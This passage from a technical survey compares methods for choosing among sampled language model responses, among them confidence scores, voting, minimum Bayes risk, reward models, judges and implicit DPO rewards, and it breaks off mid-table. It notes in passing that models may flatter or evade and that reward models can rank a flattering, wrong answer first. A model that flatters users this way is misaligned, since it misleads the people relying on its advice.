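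Kang and colleagues drew 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LiveBench-Math, a set of problems released after the model, and selected among the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. When they selected by average log-probability (mean log-likelihood), accuracy stopped improving beyond about 16 candidates. Self-certainty was the only measure they tested for which accuracy kept improving up to 64.

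Average log-probability gave higher scores to longer responses, while self-certainty hardly changed with length. On harder problems from the MATH dataset, average log-probability also gave high scores to responses with no final answer, many of which repeated themselves or stopped early. Self-certainty gave these responses low scores. The accuracy comparisons don't reflect this advantage, because Kang and colleagues removed responses without a usable answer before selecting.

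### Majority and rank-weighted voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, extracts the final answer from each candidate and returns the most common one. A candidate's score is the number of candidates that share its answer, regardless of their wording or reasoning.

Kang and colleagues combined voting with confidence. Their method ranks n candidates by self-certainty and gives the candidate at rank r (n − r + 1)^p votes for its answer. At p = 0 this is majority voting, and as p grows it approaches best-of-n by self-certainty. With six candidates and p = 1, the candidates receive 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes in rank order. Suppose one wrong answer has rank 1, the correct answer has ranks 2 and 3, and a different wrong answer has ranks 4, 5 and 6. Self-certainty alone selects the first wrong answer, and majority voting selects the second. Rank-weighted voting selects the correct answer,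 which gets 9 votes while each wrong answer gets 6.

Vote counts matter more than confidence. Kang and colleagues tested a method that ignored the counts and chose the answer whose responses had the highest average self-certainty. Its accuracy on MATH with 64 candidates was 32.9%, compared with 63.4% for majority voting. The method could choose an answer that appeared once, in a very confident response, over one that appeared forty times.

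Two later papers tested the same methods on other models. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) used a small Qwen model with 8 candidates. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 256 candidates from each of five reasoning models, on olympiad mathematics and GPQA Diamond. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

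| Test | Self-certainty alone | Majority vote | Rank-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average of four benchmarks | 52.71 | 56.15 | 56.51 |
| Li and colleagues: Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | 28.73 | 31.61 | 32.22 |
| Li and colleagues: the same model, MMLU-Pro | 13.48 | 16.24 | 14.68 |
| Zhou, Zhu and colleagues: five reasoning models | 73.85 | 78.71 | 79.63 |

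Selecting by self-certainty alone scored an average of 6.7 points higher than greedy decoding on Kang and colleagues' benchmarks, where greedy decoding averaged 46.02%. But it scored 2.8 to 4.9 points lower than a plain majority vote in all four tests.

Rank-weighted voting beat majority voting in three of the four tests, by less than a point each time. For the first three rows, the rank-weighted figure is the best result from several values of p, which slightly overstates the method's accuracy. On GSM8K, Li and colleagues' accuracy rose by 2.4 points when p went from 0.1 to 0.3 and then fell again, so a gain of 0.6 points could easily be noise. Their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, are not far above guessing. Temperature mattered much more than the choice of score. Lowering it from 1 to 0.6 raised their majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K from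 31.6% to 41.3%.

### What confidence measures

Best-of-n has to compare responses to the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues measured how often a correct response had higher self-certainty than a wrong response to the same question. The rate averaged 61.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, and ranged from 52.9% for GPT-OSS-20B to 67.2% for Qwen3-8B.

Self-certainty was better at telling easy questions from hard ones. When the models answered one question correctly more often than another, the easier question had the higher average self-certainty 73.3% of the time. A score that tracks difficulty can seem better at identifying correct responses than it is. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in nine of ten responses, all with a score of 1, and a hard question correctly in one of ten, all with a score of 0. If the twenty responses are pooled, a correct response outranks a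 wrong one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Yet the score can't help choose among the responses to either question. Kang and colleagues' plots of correct and wrong responses pool many questions, so part of the separation between the two groups may come from differences in difficulty.

Confidence also depends on the form of the text. The same five models were more certain about digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than about words, so the proportion of formulas in a response affects its score. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether confidence reflects the logic of an argument by shuffling the reasoning steps or hiding the earlier steps from the model while it computed the score. Selection by self-certainty, log-likelihood or entropy remained about as accurate overall. They conclude that these scores mainly measure local fluency and how familiar the text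 is to the model.

A score that can separate hard questions from easy ones can still be used to help decide how many candidates to draw. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues drew more candidates when confidence in the first 1,000 tokens was low, and weighted the votes by confidence in the last 500. This gave 79.5% accuracy with 82% fewer tokens than a majority vote among 256 candidates. Most of the saving did not require a confidence score, since a majority vote among 32 candidates reached 78.3% with 87.5% fewer tokens.

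### Minimum Bayes risk

Majority voting needs answers that a program can extract and match. Minimum Bayes risk decoding extends the idea to any text by replacing the match with a measure of similarity, u. The score of candidate yᵢ is its average similarity to all n candidates:

score(yᵢ) = (1/n) · [u(yᵢ, y₁) + … + u(yᵢ, yₙ)].

Minimum Bayes risk decoding takes its name from decision theory, where risk means expected error. The method selects the response with the lowest expected error, assuming that the right response is a random draw from the model. That assumption is reasonable when the model is usually right.

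*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) showed that several popular methods are special cases of MBR decoding. If u is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, the score is the answer's share of the votes. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) formally proves that choosing by this score is equivalent to majority voting. If u is 1 only when two whole texts are identical, the score estimates the text's probability, and the method searches for the model's most likely response. With softer measures of similarity, differently worded responses can raise each other's scores.

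Here is an invented example with the ibuprofen question. Three candidates wrongly say that the combination is safe, and one gives the correct warning.

| Candidate | Similarity to R1 | to R2 | to R3 | to C | Average over the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: reassurance | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| R2: reassurance | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| R3: reassurance | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.50 |
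| C: correct warning | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.23 |

R1 wins because it is the most typical response. Including each candidate's similarity to itself, as the formula does, would not change the ranking. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the winner as the most central candidate. It also uses the same score to regularize selection by a reward model, which a later section covers.

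More candidates would not help C. Suppose the model gives the correct warning 25% of the time and the same wrong reassurance otherwise. A majority vote is right 25% of the time with one candidate, 10% with five and 2% with fifteen, even though fifteen candidates include at least one correct warning 99% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that as the number of candidates grows, the vote's accuracy on a question approaches 100% if the model's most common answer is correct, and zero if it is wrong.

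The correct answer can win with less than half of the votes. For example, 30% is enough if the wrong answers are spread over many values with a few percent each. In arithmetic, different mistakes often lead to different numbers, which splits the wrong votes. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every mistake adds a vote for it.

The similarity measure adds errors of its own. Bertsch and colleagues review evidence from machine translation, where BLEU, a measure of word overlap, favored shorter sentences. COMET, a trained measure of translation quality, led to more mistakes in names and numbers because it is not sensitive enough to them. In medical advice, a measure that is barely affected by a changed dose or a missing "not" would score a dangerous response as nearly identical to a safe one.

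### Sharpening the candidates before a vote

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* explains why voting among samples from the power distribution can fail, even when sampling from it makes a single response more likely to be correct. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, in two wordings with probabilities of 22% and 18%. It gives one wrong answer 30% of the time, always in the same words, and thirty other wrong answers 1% of the time each. A vote among many ordinary samples selects the correct answer, by 40% to 30%.

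At α = 2, squaring and rescaling these probabilities raises the correct answer to 46% and the main wrong answer to 52%. A single response is now more likely to be correct, but a vote among many will select the wrong answer. This happens because sharpening, as described earlier, favours a single likely text over an answer that can be written in several ways. The paper found the same pattern in real outputs. In one setting, sharpening raised the average probability of a correct response from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer's average lead over the most likely wrong answer fell from 13 points to −7.

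To measure the effect on accuracy, the paper drew eight responses per problem at temperature 1 and compared an equal vote with one that weighted the same responses to imitate the power distribution at α = 4. It used three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and benchmarks in code, mathematics and physics. The weighted vote was worse in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, the equal vote's accuracy was 34.1% and the weighted vote's was 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single response.

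The size of the weights helps explain this. Each response's vote is multiplied by its probability to the power α − 1, where α − 1 = 3 here. If one response has a log-likelihood 5 units above the next, its vote counts about 3 million times as much. The vote then becomes best-of-n by total log-likelihood, which favours short responses. On problems where the log-likelihoods are close together, the same α has little effect.

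*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* therefore replaces the raw log-likelihood with its rank among the candidates, much as Kang and colleagues did with self-certainty, and limits the extra weight given to the top-ranked responses. Compared with an equal vote, this weighting improved accuracy in five of the nine combinations and never lowered it by more than about one point.

### Where agreement is a usable score

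Agreement works best on questions that the model usually gets right and that have short answers a program can compare. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested voting on arithmetic puzzles and grade-school mathematics, using only problems where the 32 candidates included both right and wrong answers. The vote was correct more than 99% of the time when most candidates were right, but it did no better than picking a candidate at random when most were wrong.

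Even a perfect scoring function could correct only some of the majority vote's errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time across three models. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 responses only 43% of the time.

Voting falls further short of the best available candidate when the task is recalling facts. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sampled 32 responses per question from Qwen3-14B. On NQ-open, a set of factual questions, voting chose the correct answer for 49.2% of questions, although 69.5% had a correct answer among their candidates. On TriviaQA, doubling the candidates from 16 to 32 raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points. If a model has learned a false fact, most of its samples may repeat it, and their agreement then makes the error look well supported.

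Agreement can help with longer outputs if the similarity measure captures what matters. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* selected programs by their similarity to the other candidates, which beat a single sample by 2 to 7 points for all three models. Asking a model to pick the most consistent response is less reliable. When Kang and colleagues tried this on programming problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did worse than greedy decoding, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did better. Selecting by self-certainty beat greedy decoding with both models.

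A request for advice about a dying parent, or about reporting a colleague's misconduct, has no short answer to count across candidates and, unlike a programming task, no tests to show whether a response works. If the model tends to flatter or evade, the response most similar to the others will probably do the same. None of these experiments measured helpfulness or harmlessness, so they give no evidence that agreement can identify the better response to such requests.

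## Reward models and judges that score complete responses

A reward model adds outside information about which answers people find helpful or safe, unlike likelihood, confidence and agreement, which all come from the reference model's own output. People compare pairs of responses, and a developer trains the reward model to predict their choices. The trained model takes a prompt and one complete response and returns a single number. A judge is a language model that takes one or more responses, often with written instructions about what to look for, and outputs a grade or the name of a winner.

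### From preference pairs to one number

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model. A language model writes two responses to each prompt in a large collection, and a person or another model marks the better one. The reward model starts as an ordinary language model. The developer replaces the layer that produces next-token probabilities with one that turns the model's last internal state into a single number, r(x,y), for prompt x and response y.

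Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)])).

In the ibuprofen example, the flattering answer D scored 1.7 and the accurate answer C scored 1.4. This gap of 0.3 predicts that 57% of raters would choose D over C. The gap of 2.4 between C and "ask your doctor" predicts that 92% would choose C.

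The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))).

The loss is 0.85 if a rater picks C over D and 0.55 if the rater picks D. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave the opposite choice, which is 0.57 when a rater picks C over D and 0.08 when a rater picks C over "ask your doctor". Pairs that the model already predicts well therefore have little influence on training.

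If many raters compare the same two responses, the loss is lowest when the predicted fraction who prefer the first response matches the actual fraction, p. The gap between the two scores is then log(p / (1 − p)). The gap therefore measures how widely raters agree, not how much better the response is. Suppose two thirds of raters miss the error in the wrong answer B and prefer its reassuring tone to C's warning. The loss is lowest when B scores log 2, or about 0.69, above C, however dangerous the error. Collecting more choices from similar raters would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

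Some developers train the reward model by regression instead. Raters grade each response on attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, and the model learns to predict the grades by minimising squared error. Best-of-n ranks candidates by a single score, so the developer has to choose weights for combining the attributes. Ahrabian and colleagues searched for the weights that ordered the most validation pairs correctly. A preference-tuned language model can also provide an implicit reward without a separate scoring layer.

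### Scores for different prompts

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about ibuprofen and subtracting 5 from the score of every poem about autumn would not change the predicted preferences or the loss. The training data therefore determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt.

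Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not affect best-of-n, which compares answers to one prompt. It does not affect soft best-of-n either, because the constant multiplies every candidate's weight by the same factor and cancels. It does affect rules with fixed thresholds, such as "stop sampling when a candidate scores above 1" or "refer the question to a person if the best score is below 0". These rules assume that a score has the same meaning for every prompt, which the loss does not enforce. Scores may still be roughly comparable because one network scores all the prompts, but a developer would have to check this on real data.

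The loss does fix the scale of the scores, because doubling them all changes the predicted probabilities. A gap of 1 between two responses always predicts a 73% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. Researchers often rescale reward models afterwards to compare them, and a gap of 1 then no longer corresponds to 73%.

### What the scores capture and distort

A reward model learns what its raters preferred among the kinds of responses they saw, and its scores may be much less useful for other kinds. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, tested four reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of responses from educational applications. Teachers of the relevant subjects had chosen the better response in each pair. The reward models agreed with the teachers on 50.1% to 56.5% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the shortfall may come from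 disagreement among teachers, but a reward model with agreement this close to chance is of little use for selecting answers.

The loss also rewards any feature that helps predict the raters' choices. If longer or more flattering responses won more often in the training pairs, length and flattery raise the score, even on prompts where they make the answer worse. RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts, tests for this with right and wrong answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. It compares every right version with every wrong version, so some pairs contain a short, plain, correct answer and a long, formatted, wrong one. The same four reward models scored the right answer higher in 67.6% to 71.3% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

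Another experiment by Wang, Wu and colleagues compares sensitivity to facts with sensitivity to presentation. Their scorer, ProbeRM, rates a response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context, and averages the five ratings. They had a language model damage each of 200 good responses in one respect at a time, and people checked the edits.

| Damage to the response | Fall in accuracy mark | Fall in clarity mark | Fall in average of all five |
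|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Less clear | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Wang, Wu and colleagues correctly emphasise that each kind of damaging edit lowered the mark for the quality it targeted more than any other mark. But the accuracy mark fell four times as far when a response was made less clear as when it was made less accurate. The edits may not have been equally severe, so the exact ratio means little. Still, a scorer like this could easily prefer a clear answer with a factual error to a correct but badly written one.

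Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, found a similar problem with questions about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. They edited responses by changing the cultural fact itself, which should change the score a great deal. They also made three superficial edits, which should change it very little: removing the name of the culture, translating the response and rephrasing it. The superficial edits changed the score more than the factual edit did in all but the strongest of the five reward models that output a single number.

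The language model that a reward model starts from also limits what the reward model can detect. If its internal state is nearly the same for a correct proof and a subtly wrong one, the scoring layer cannot tell them apart. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 language models in the same way and tested them on RewardBench, which contains about 3,000 response pairs. Replacing the popular Llama 3 models with the best alternative of similar size improved the results by 3% to 14%. A reward model trained from the raw 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 72.9, while one trained from a version already fine-tuned on example answers scored 84.2.

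### Why best-of-n needs only the right order

Most benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy, meaning the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Such a model gives its highest score to the candidate with the highest true reward, whatever the size of the gaps between scores, and no selection rule can return a better candidate.

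Reinforcement learning does depend on the gaps between scores, because it changes the language model in proportion to how much better one response scores than another. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when the responses the model is likely to write all have nearly the same score (low reward variance). The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a hundredfold drop in variance raises this lower bound by a factor of 4.6.

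They confirmed this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. One reward model ordered every pair correctly but gave likely responses similar rewards. It raised the true reward more slowly than reward models that ordered only 59% to 66% of the language model's own response pairs correctly. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on those pairs. How well a reward model trains a language model is therefore weak evidence of how well it will select among candidates, and one that does well in best-of-n may still train a model poorly.

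A reward model's accuracy does not show whether its mistakes affect best-of-n. Suppose the true order of the ibuprofen answers is C, D, A, B, from best to worst. A scorer that only swaps A and B orders five of the six pairs correctly and still selects C. One that only swaps C and D has the same 83% accuracy but selects D, the flattering answer. Only the top of the ranking matters, and as the number of candidates grows, more of the responses there have scores that are too high, which is one cause of the decline at large n.

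A reward model's accuracy also depends on which models wrote the responses in its training and test pairs. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs from a public dataset whose responses came from other models. It ordered 76.2% of such pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs written by the 2.8-billion-parameter model. A reward model trained on that model's pairs ordered 63.0% of the public pairs and 66.0% of the model's pairs correctly. Best-of-n draws all its candidates from one reference model, so the relevant measure is accuracy on pairs written by that model, and a public benchmark may overstate it.

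### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench that resembles best-of-n more closely. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model scores one correct and three wrong responses and succeeds only if the correct one gets the highest score, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that a reward model was trained on them. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench.

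The benchmark covers six domains, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The table shows results for Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters), which had the highest overall score of the reward models in the 2025 paper, and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a judge.

| Domain | What the correct response has to beat | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
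| Factuality | Responses with factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | Responses that break a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | Wrong solutions | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | Responses that wrongly comply or wrongly refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | Responses that drift from the request | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | 81.2 | 81.1 |
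| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The ties domain has its own scoring rule. For a request to name a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good. A reward model does well if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The spread among right answers matters little for ordinary best-of-n, which can return any of them, but it does matter for soft best-of-n and next-token reweighting, where arbitrary score differences change the probabilities.

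Models scored lowest on precise instruction following. Of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, only Skywork-Reward-V2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 60% on it. Malik and colleagues used short programs to check whether responses followed the instructions, and a developer who knows the instruction in advance can do the same instead of using a reward model. Mathematics was also hard for most reward models, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better there than Skywork-Reward-V2.

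Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts how well reward models select responses. They drew 16 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had each of 113 reward models select one, and measured the results on seven tests of mathematics, code, factual recall, reasoning and instruction following. Average benchmark scores and average best-of-16 results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. Factuality was the benchmark's most predictive domain, and scores in its mathematics domain predicted results well in both mathematics and code.

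This is strong evidence that RewardBench 2 separates good reward models from poor ones, but weaker evidence that it can identify the better of two good ones. Malik and colleagues trained many of the 113 reward models themselves with different data and settings. This produced a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. A correlation of 0.87 also leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. None of the seven tests measured harmlessness, so the result does not show that a high safety score leads to safer selections.

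The same benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. In 17 training runs, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Reward models built from a different base model than the language model being trained often did badly despite high scores. Best-of-n sampling did not have this problem, which fits Razin and colleagues' distinction between ranking a model's responses and training one.

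### When the benchmark and the task differ

Two people may want different answers to the same question. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, with notes on what each user wanted to know. A language model wrote two responses to each question, one that covered those points and one that avoided them. Human raters found both accurate and relevant, and the responses that avoided the points still averaged at least 4.3 out of 5 for general quality. The two responses differed mainly in how well they suited the user.

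When the models did not receive the user's profile, the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9% (guessing gives 50%), achieved by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When Gemini 3 Flash received the notes on what the user wanted, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the response has to give every user the same ranking.

Ma and colleagues then ran best-of-16 with six reward models, drawing candidates from a language model with only half a billion parameters. A judge graded each selected response against the user's notes. The benchmark figures in the table are averages over the three subject areas.

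| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 grade | Rank in best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 5 |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 4 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 2 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.26. Ma and colleagues describe the link between their benchmark and best-of-n results as strong, and it is at least stronger than the 0.09 they found for two earlier personalised benchmarks. But with six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The result also depends heavily on InternLM2 1.8B, which is the least accurate model on the benchmark but second in best-of-16. Leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.70. The experiment therefore can't establish whether the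 benchmark predicts selection well or badly. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but the uncertainty comes from having only six models to rank.

Differences between the two sets of candidates may also have weakened the link. The benchmark pairs two well-written responses, only one of which suits the user. Sixteen responses from a tiny language model probably also vary in basic quality, so a reward model could do well by avoiding the bad ones, even if its scores didn't reflect the user's interests at all.

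Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind for cultural knowledge. Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each with one suitable response and three unsuitable ones. Twenty reward models then selected among 16 responses to questions from three other cultural tests. CARB scores correlated strongly and positively with the results for several reference models. Scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench into other languages, correlated only weakly. Both comparisons used the same reward models, so the difference came from the content of the benchmarks, since translated general questions do not test cultural knowledge such as which greeting is polite in Korea.

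Scores on RewardBench 2 and CARB both predicted how well reward models selected responses on tasks that resembled the benchmarks' content. A developer can use such benchmarks to rule out weak reward models, but should compare the remaining ones on responses the reference model generates for the kinds of requests it will receive.

### Grades and comparisons from a judge

A judge can grade each response separately or compare responses in pairs. Separate grading takes one call per candidate, and the judge usually grades on a scale from 1 to 5. The program selects the response with the highest grade, but ties are common because there are so few possible grades. If three of ten solutions to a mathematics problem share the top grade and two of those three are correct, a program that breaks the tie at random has a two-thirds chance of selecting a correct solution.

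A judge that compares responses in pairs doesn't need a fixed scale. In a round-robin, the judge compares every pair, and the response with the most wins is selected. This takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for 10 candidates, 120 for 16 and 2,016 for 64, while a reward model needs only n scores.

The order of the responses also tends to influence judges' verdicts. A program can have the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, and count a tie if the verdicts differ, but this doubles the number of comparisons. Randomising the order avoids the extra comparisons, but it only prevents the bias from consistently favouring the same candidate and leaves individual verdicts unreliable.

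Pairwise verdicts can also be circular. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so each gets one point and the round-robin leaves them tied. A reward model gives each response a single number, so its scores can't form such a cycle. But they can still rank the responses in the wrong order, so consistency alone doesn't make the reward model the better scorer.

### How much judges improve selection

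*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark that measures how much a judge improves a language model's answers. It covers mathematics, programming and instruction following, and tests ten judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters on responses from eight language models. The judges choose among complete responses, guide unfinished ones, and write criticism that the language model uses to revise its answer.

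For the selection task, the language model writes one response by greedy decoding and nine at temperature 1, and the judge selects one of the ten. JETTS measures the result by normalised helpfulness:

h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy).

Here p_judge is the performance of the responses the judge selects, p_greedy is that of the greedy responses, and p_oracle is that of a perfect selector. The value of h is 1 when the judge always picks the best of the ten candidates and 0 when it does no better than greedy decoding. For example, if greedy decoding solves 60% of the problems and 80% have at least one correct candidate, a judge with h = 0.177 raises the share solved to 63.5%.

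| Scorer | Normalised helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best of three reward models | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

Even the best judge achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement. Several small judges did worse than returning the greedy response. The best reward model, which had at most 27 billion parameters, beat every judge of comparable or smaller size and one of the three 70-billion-parameter judges.

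These averages combine very different results across tasks. Judges helped most with instruction following, less with mathematics, and mostly made results worse in programming. Within instruction following, pairwise judging improved answers to everyday requests in AlpacaEval but did not help on IFEval, where programs check whether a response obeys exact instructions. On two mathematics benchmarks, no judge reliably beat a majority vote.

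Judges much smaller than the language model generally did not help it with mathematics. When the judge was about a tenth of the model's size, as when an 8-billion-parameter judge selected among answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, average helpfulness was negative. Even small judges helped with instruction following, perhaps because judging whether a response meets a request takes less skill than finding an error in a hard calculation.

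Pairwise comparison worked better than separate grades on nearly every dataset. Judges that graded responses separately were too lenient, and the most lenient gave all ten responses the same high grade. The outcome could then range from very poor to nearly perfect, depending on how the program broke the ties. Zhou, Xu and colleagues also read more than 100 revisions made after the judges' written criticism. Some judges gave high grades to wrong answers because they were easy to follow, and others criticised minor points of style in fully correct answers.

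Scores on the original RewardBench understate how much a judge's size matters. Skywork-Critic scored only 4% lower there with 8 billion parameters than with 70 billion, but in JETTS the larger version was more than four times as helpful. Zhou, Xu and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because each pair contains responses from two different models, so differences in style can indicate which response is better. Candidates from a single model have fewer such differences. Razin and colleagues' reward model had the same weakness, doing well on a public dataset but badly on one model's own responses.

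### Accuracy and cost in newer comparisons

The JETTS judges are now old, and more recent results for large general-purpose models are better, though neither judges nor reward models are always more accurate. Seven of the ten best scorers on CARB were general language models acting as judges. The best of these, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 76.5%, while the best ordinary reward model scored 73.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also beat all the reward models on Personalized RewardBench. But on RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model had a higher average than any judge in the 2025 paper.

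Reward models and judges differ more clearly in how much computation they need. A reward model reads a response once and computes one number, while a judge usually writes an explanation token by token. Wang, Wu and colleagues measured both on the same two GPUs, using RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs that test whether a scorer can identify the correct answer in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

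| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | Time | JudgeBench | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, 8B (earlier version) | 71.5% | 426 s | 60.8% | 158 s |
| Qwen3 judge, 8B | 52.3% | 1,401 s | 51.3% | 2,403 s |
| Same judge with written criteria | 57.8% | 2,853 s | 52.7% | 3,061 s |
| RM-R1 reasoning judge, 7B | – | – | 62.1% | 8,020 s |
| ProbeRM, 8B | 69.5% | 502 s | 65.3% | 149 s |

On RewardBench 2, the plain judge was 19 points less accurate than the reward model and took 3.3 times as long. Giving the judge written criteria raised its accuracy by 5.5 points but doubled its time. On JudgeBench, the comparison used a reasoning judge, which its developer had trained to think through its verdicts. It was 1.3 points more accurate than the reward model, a difference of about eight pairs out of 620, and took 51 times as long. These measurements cover only small judges, and a large commercial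 model would probably be more accurate and more expensive.

ProbeRM is meant to apply a judge's criteria at a reward model's speed. Two large language models first graded 20,000 responses on five qualities, including accuracy and clarity. Wang, Wu and colleagues then fitted five linear formulas that predict these grades from the internal states of a frozen 8-billion-parameter model. Scoring a new response takes one forward pass, without generating any text. Averaged over four benchmarks, ProbeRM scored 68.1%, compared with 64.7% for an earlier Skywork reward model. But the comparison left out Skywork-Reward-V2, which has the same number of parameters and had already scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2 in 2025, nearly 15 points more than ProbeRM scored on that benchmark.

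## The log-probability ratio between two models as the score

A language model and a preference-tuned version of it can together provide a reward, without the extra layer that an ordinary reward model needs to turn its internal state into a number. The score of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the untuned one. Researchers call this the implicit reward because it comes from the change in probabilities that tuning caused and needs no separate scorer.

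### Recovering a reward from a tuned model

The formula comes from rearranging the tilted distribution, π*(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = λ · log[π*(y|x) / p(y|x)] + λ · log Z(x).

The last term is a constant for each prompt, which best-of-n can ignore. Someone who has both models can therefore rank responses by the reward without having the reward model. (Papers on preference tuning write β for the λ in this formula.)

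The derivation assumes that π* exactly solves the KL-regularised objective, which real training only approximates. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method from 2023, fits the ratio itself. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with λ · log[π(y|x)/p(y|x)] and adjusts π until the ratio predicts the raters' choices. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes the tuned model as a by-product of training the ratio as a reward.

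### Why the tuned model's likelihood is a different score

Ranking candidates by their probability under the tuned model can give a different order from ranking them by the log-probability ratio. Suppose tuning solved the objective exactly for the reward-model scores in the ibuprofen example, with λ = 0.05. Each candidate's tuned log-likelihood would then be its untuned log-likelihood plus its score divided by 0.05, apart from log Z, which is the same for all four candidates.

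| Candidate | Untuned log-likelihood | Reward ÷ 0.05 | Tuned log-likelihood, without log Z | Implicit reward, without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
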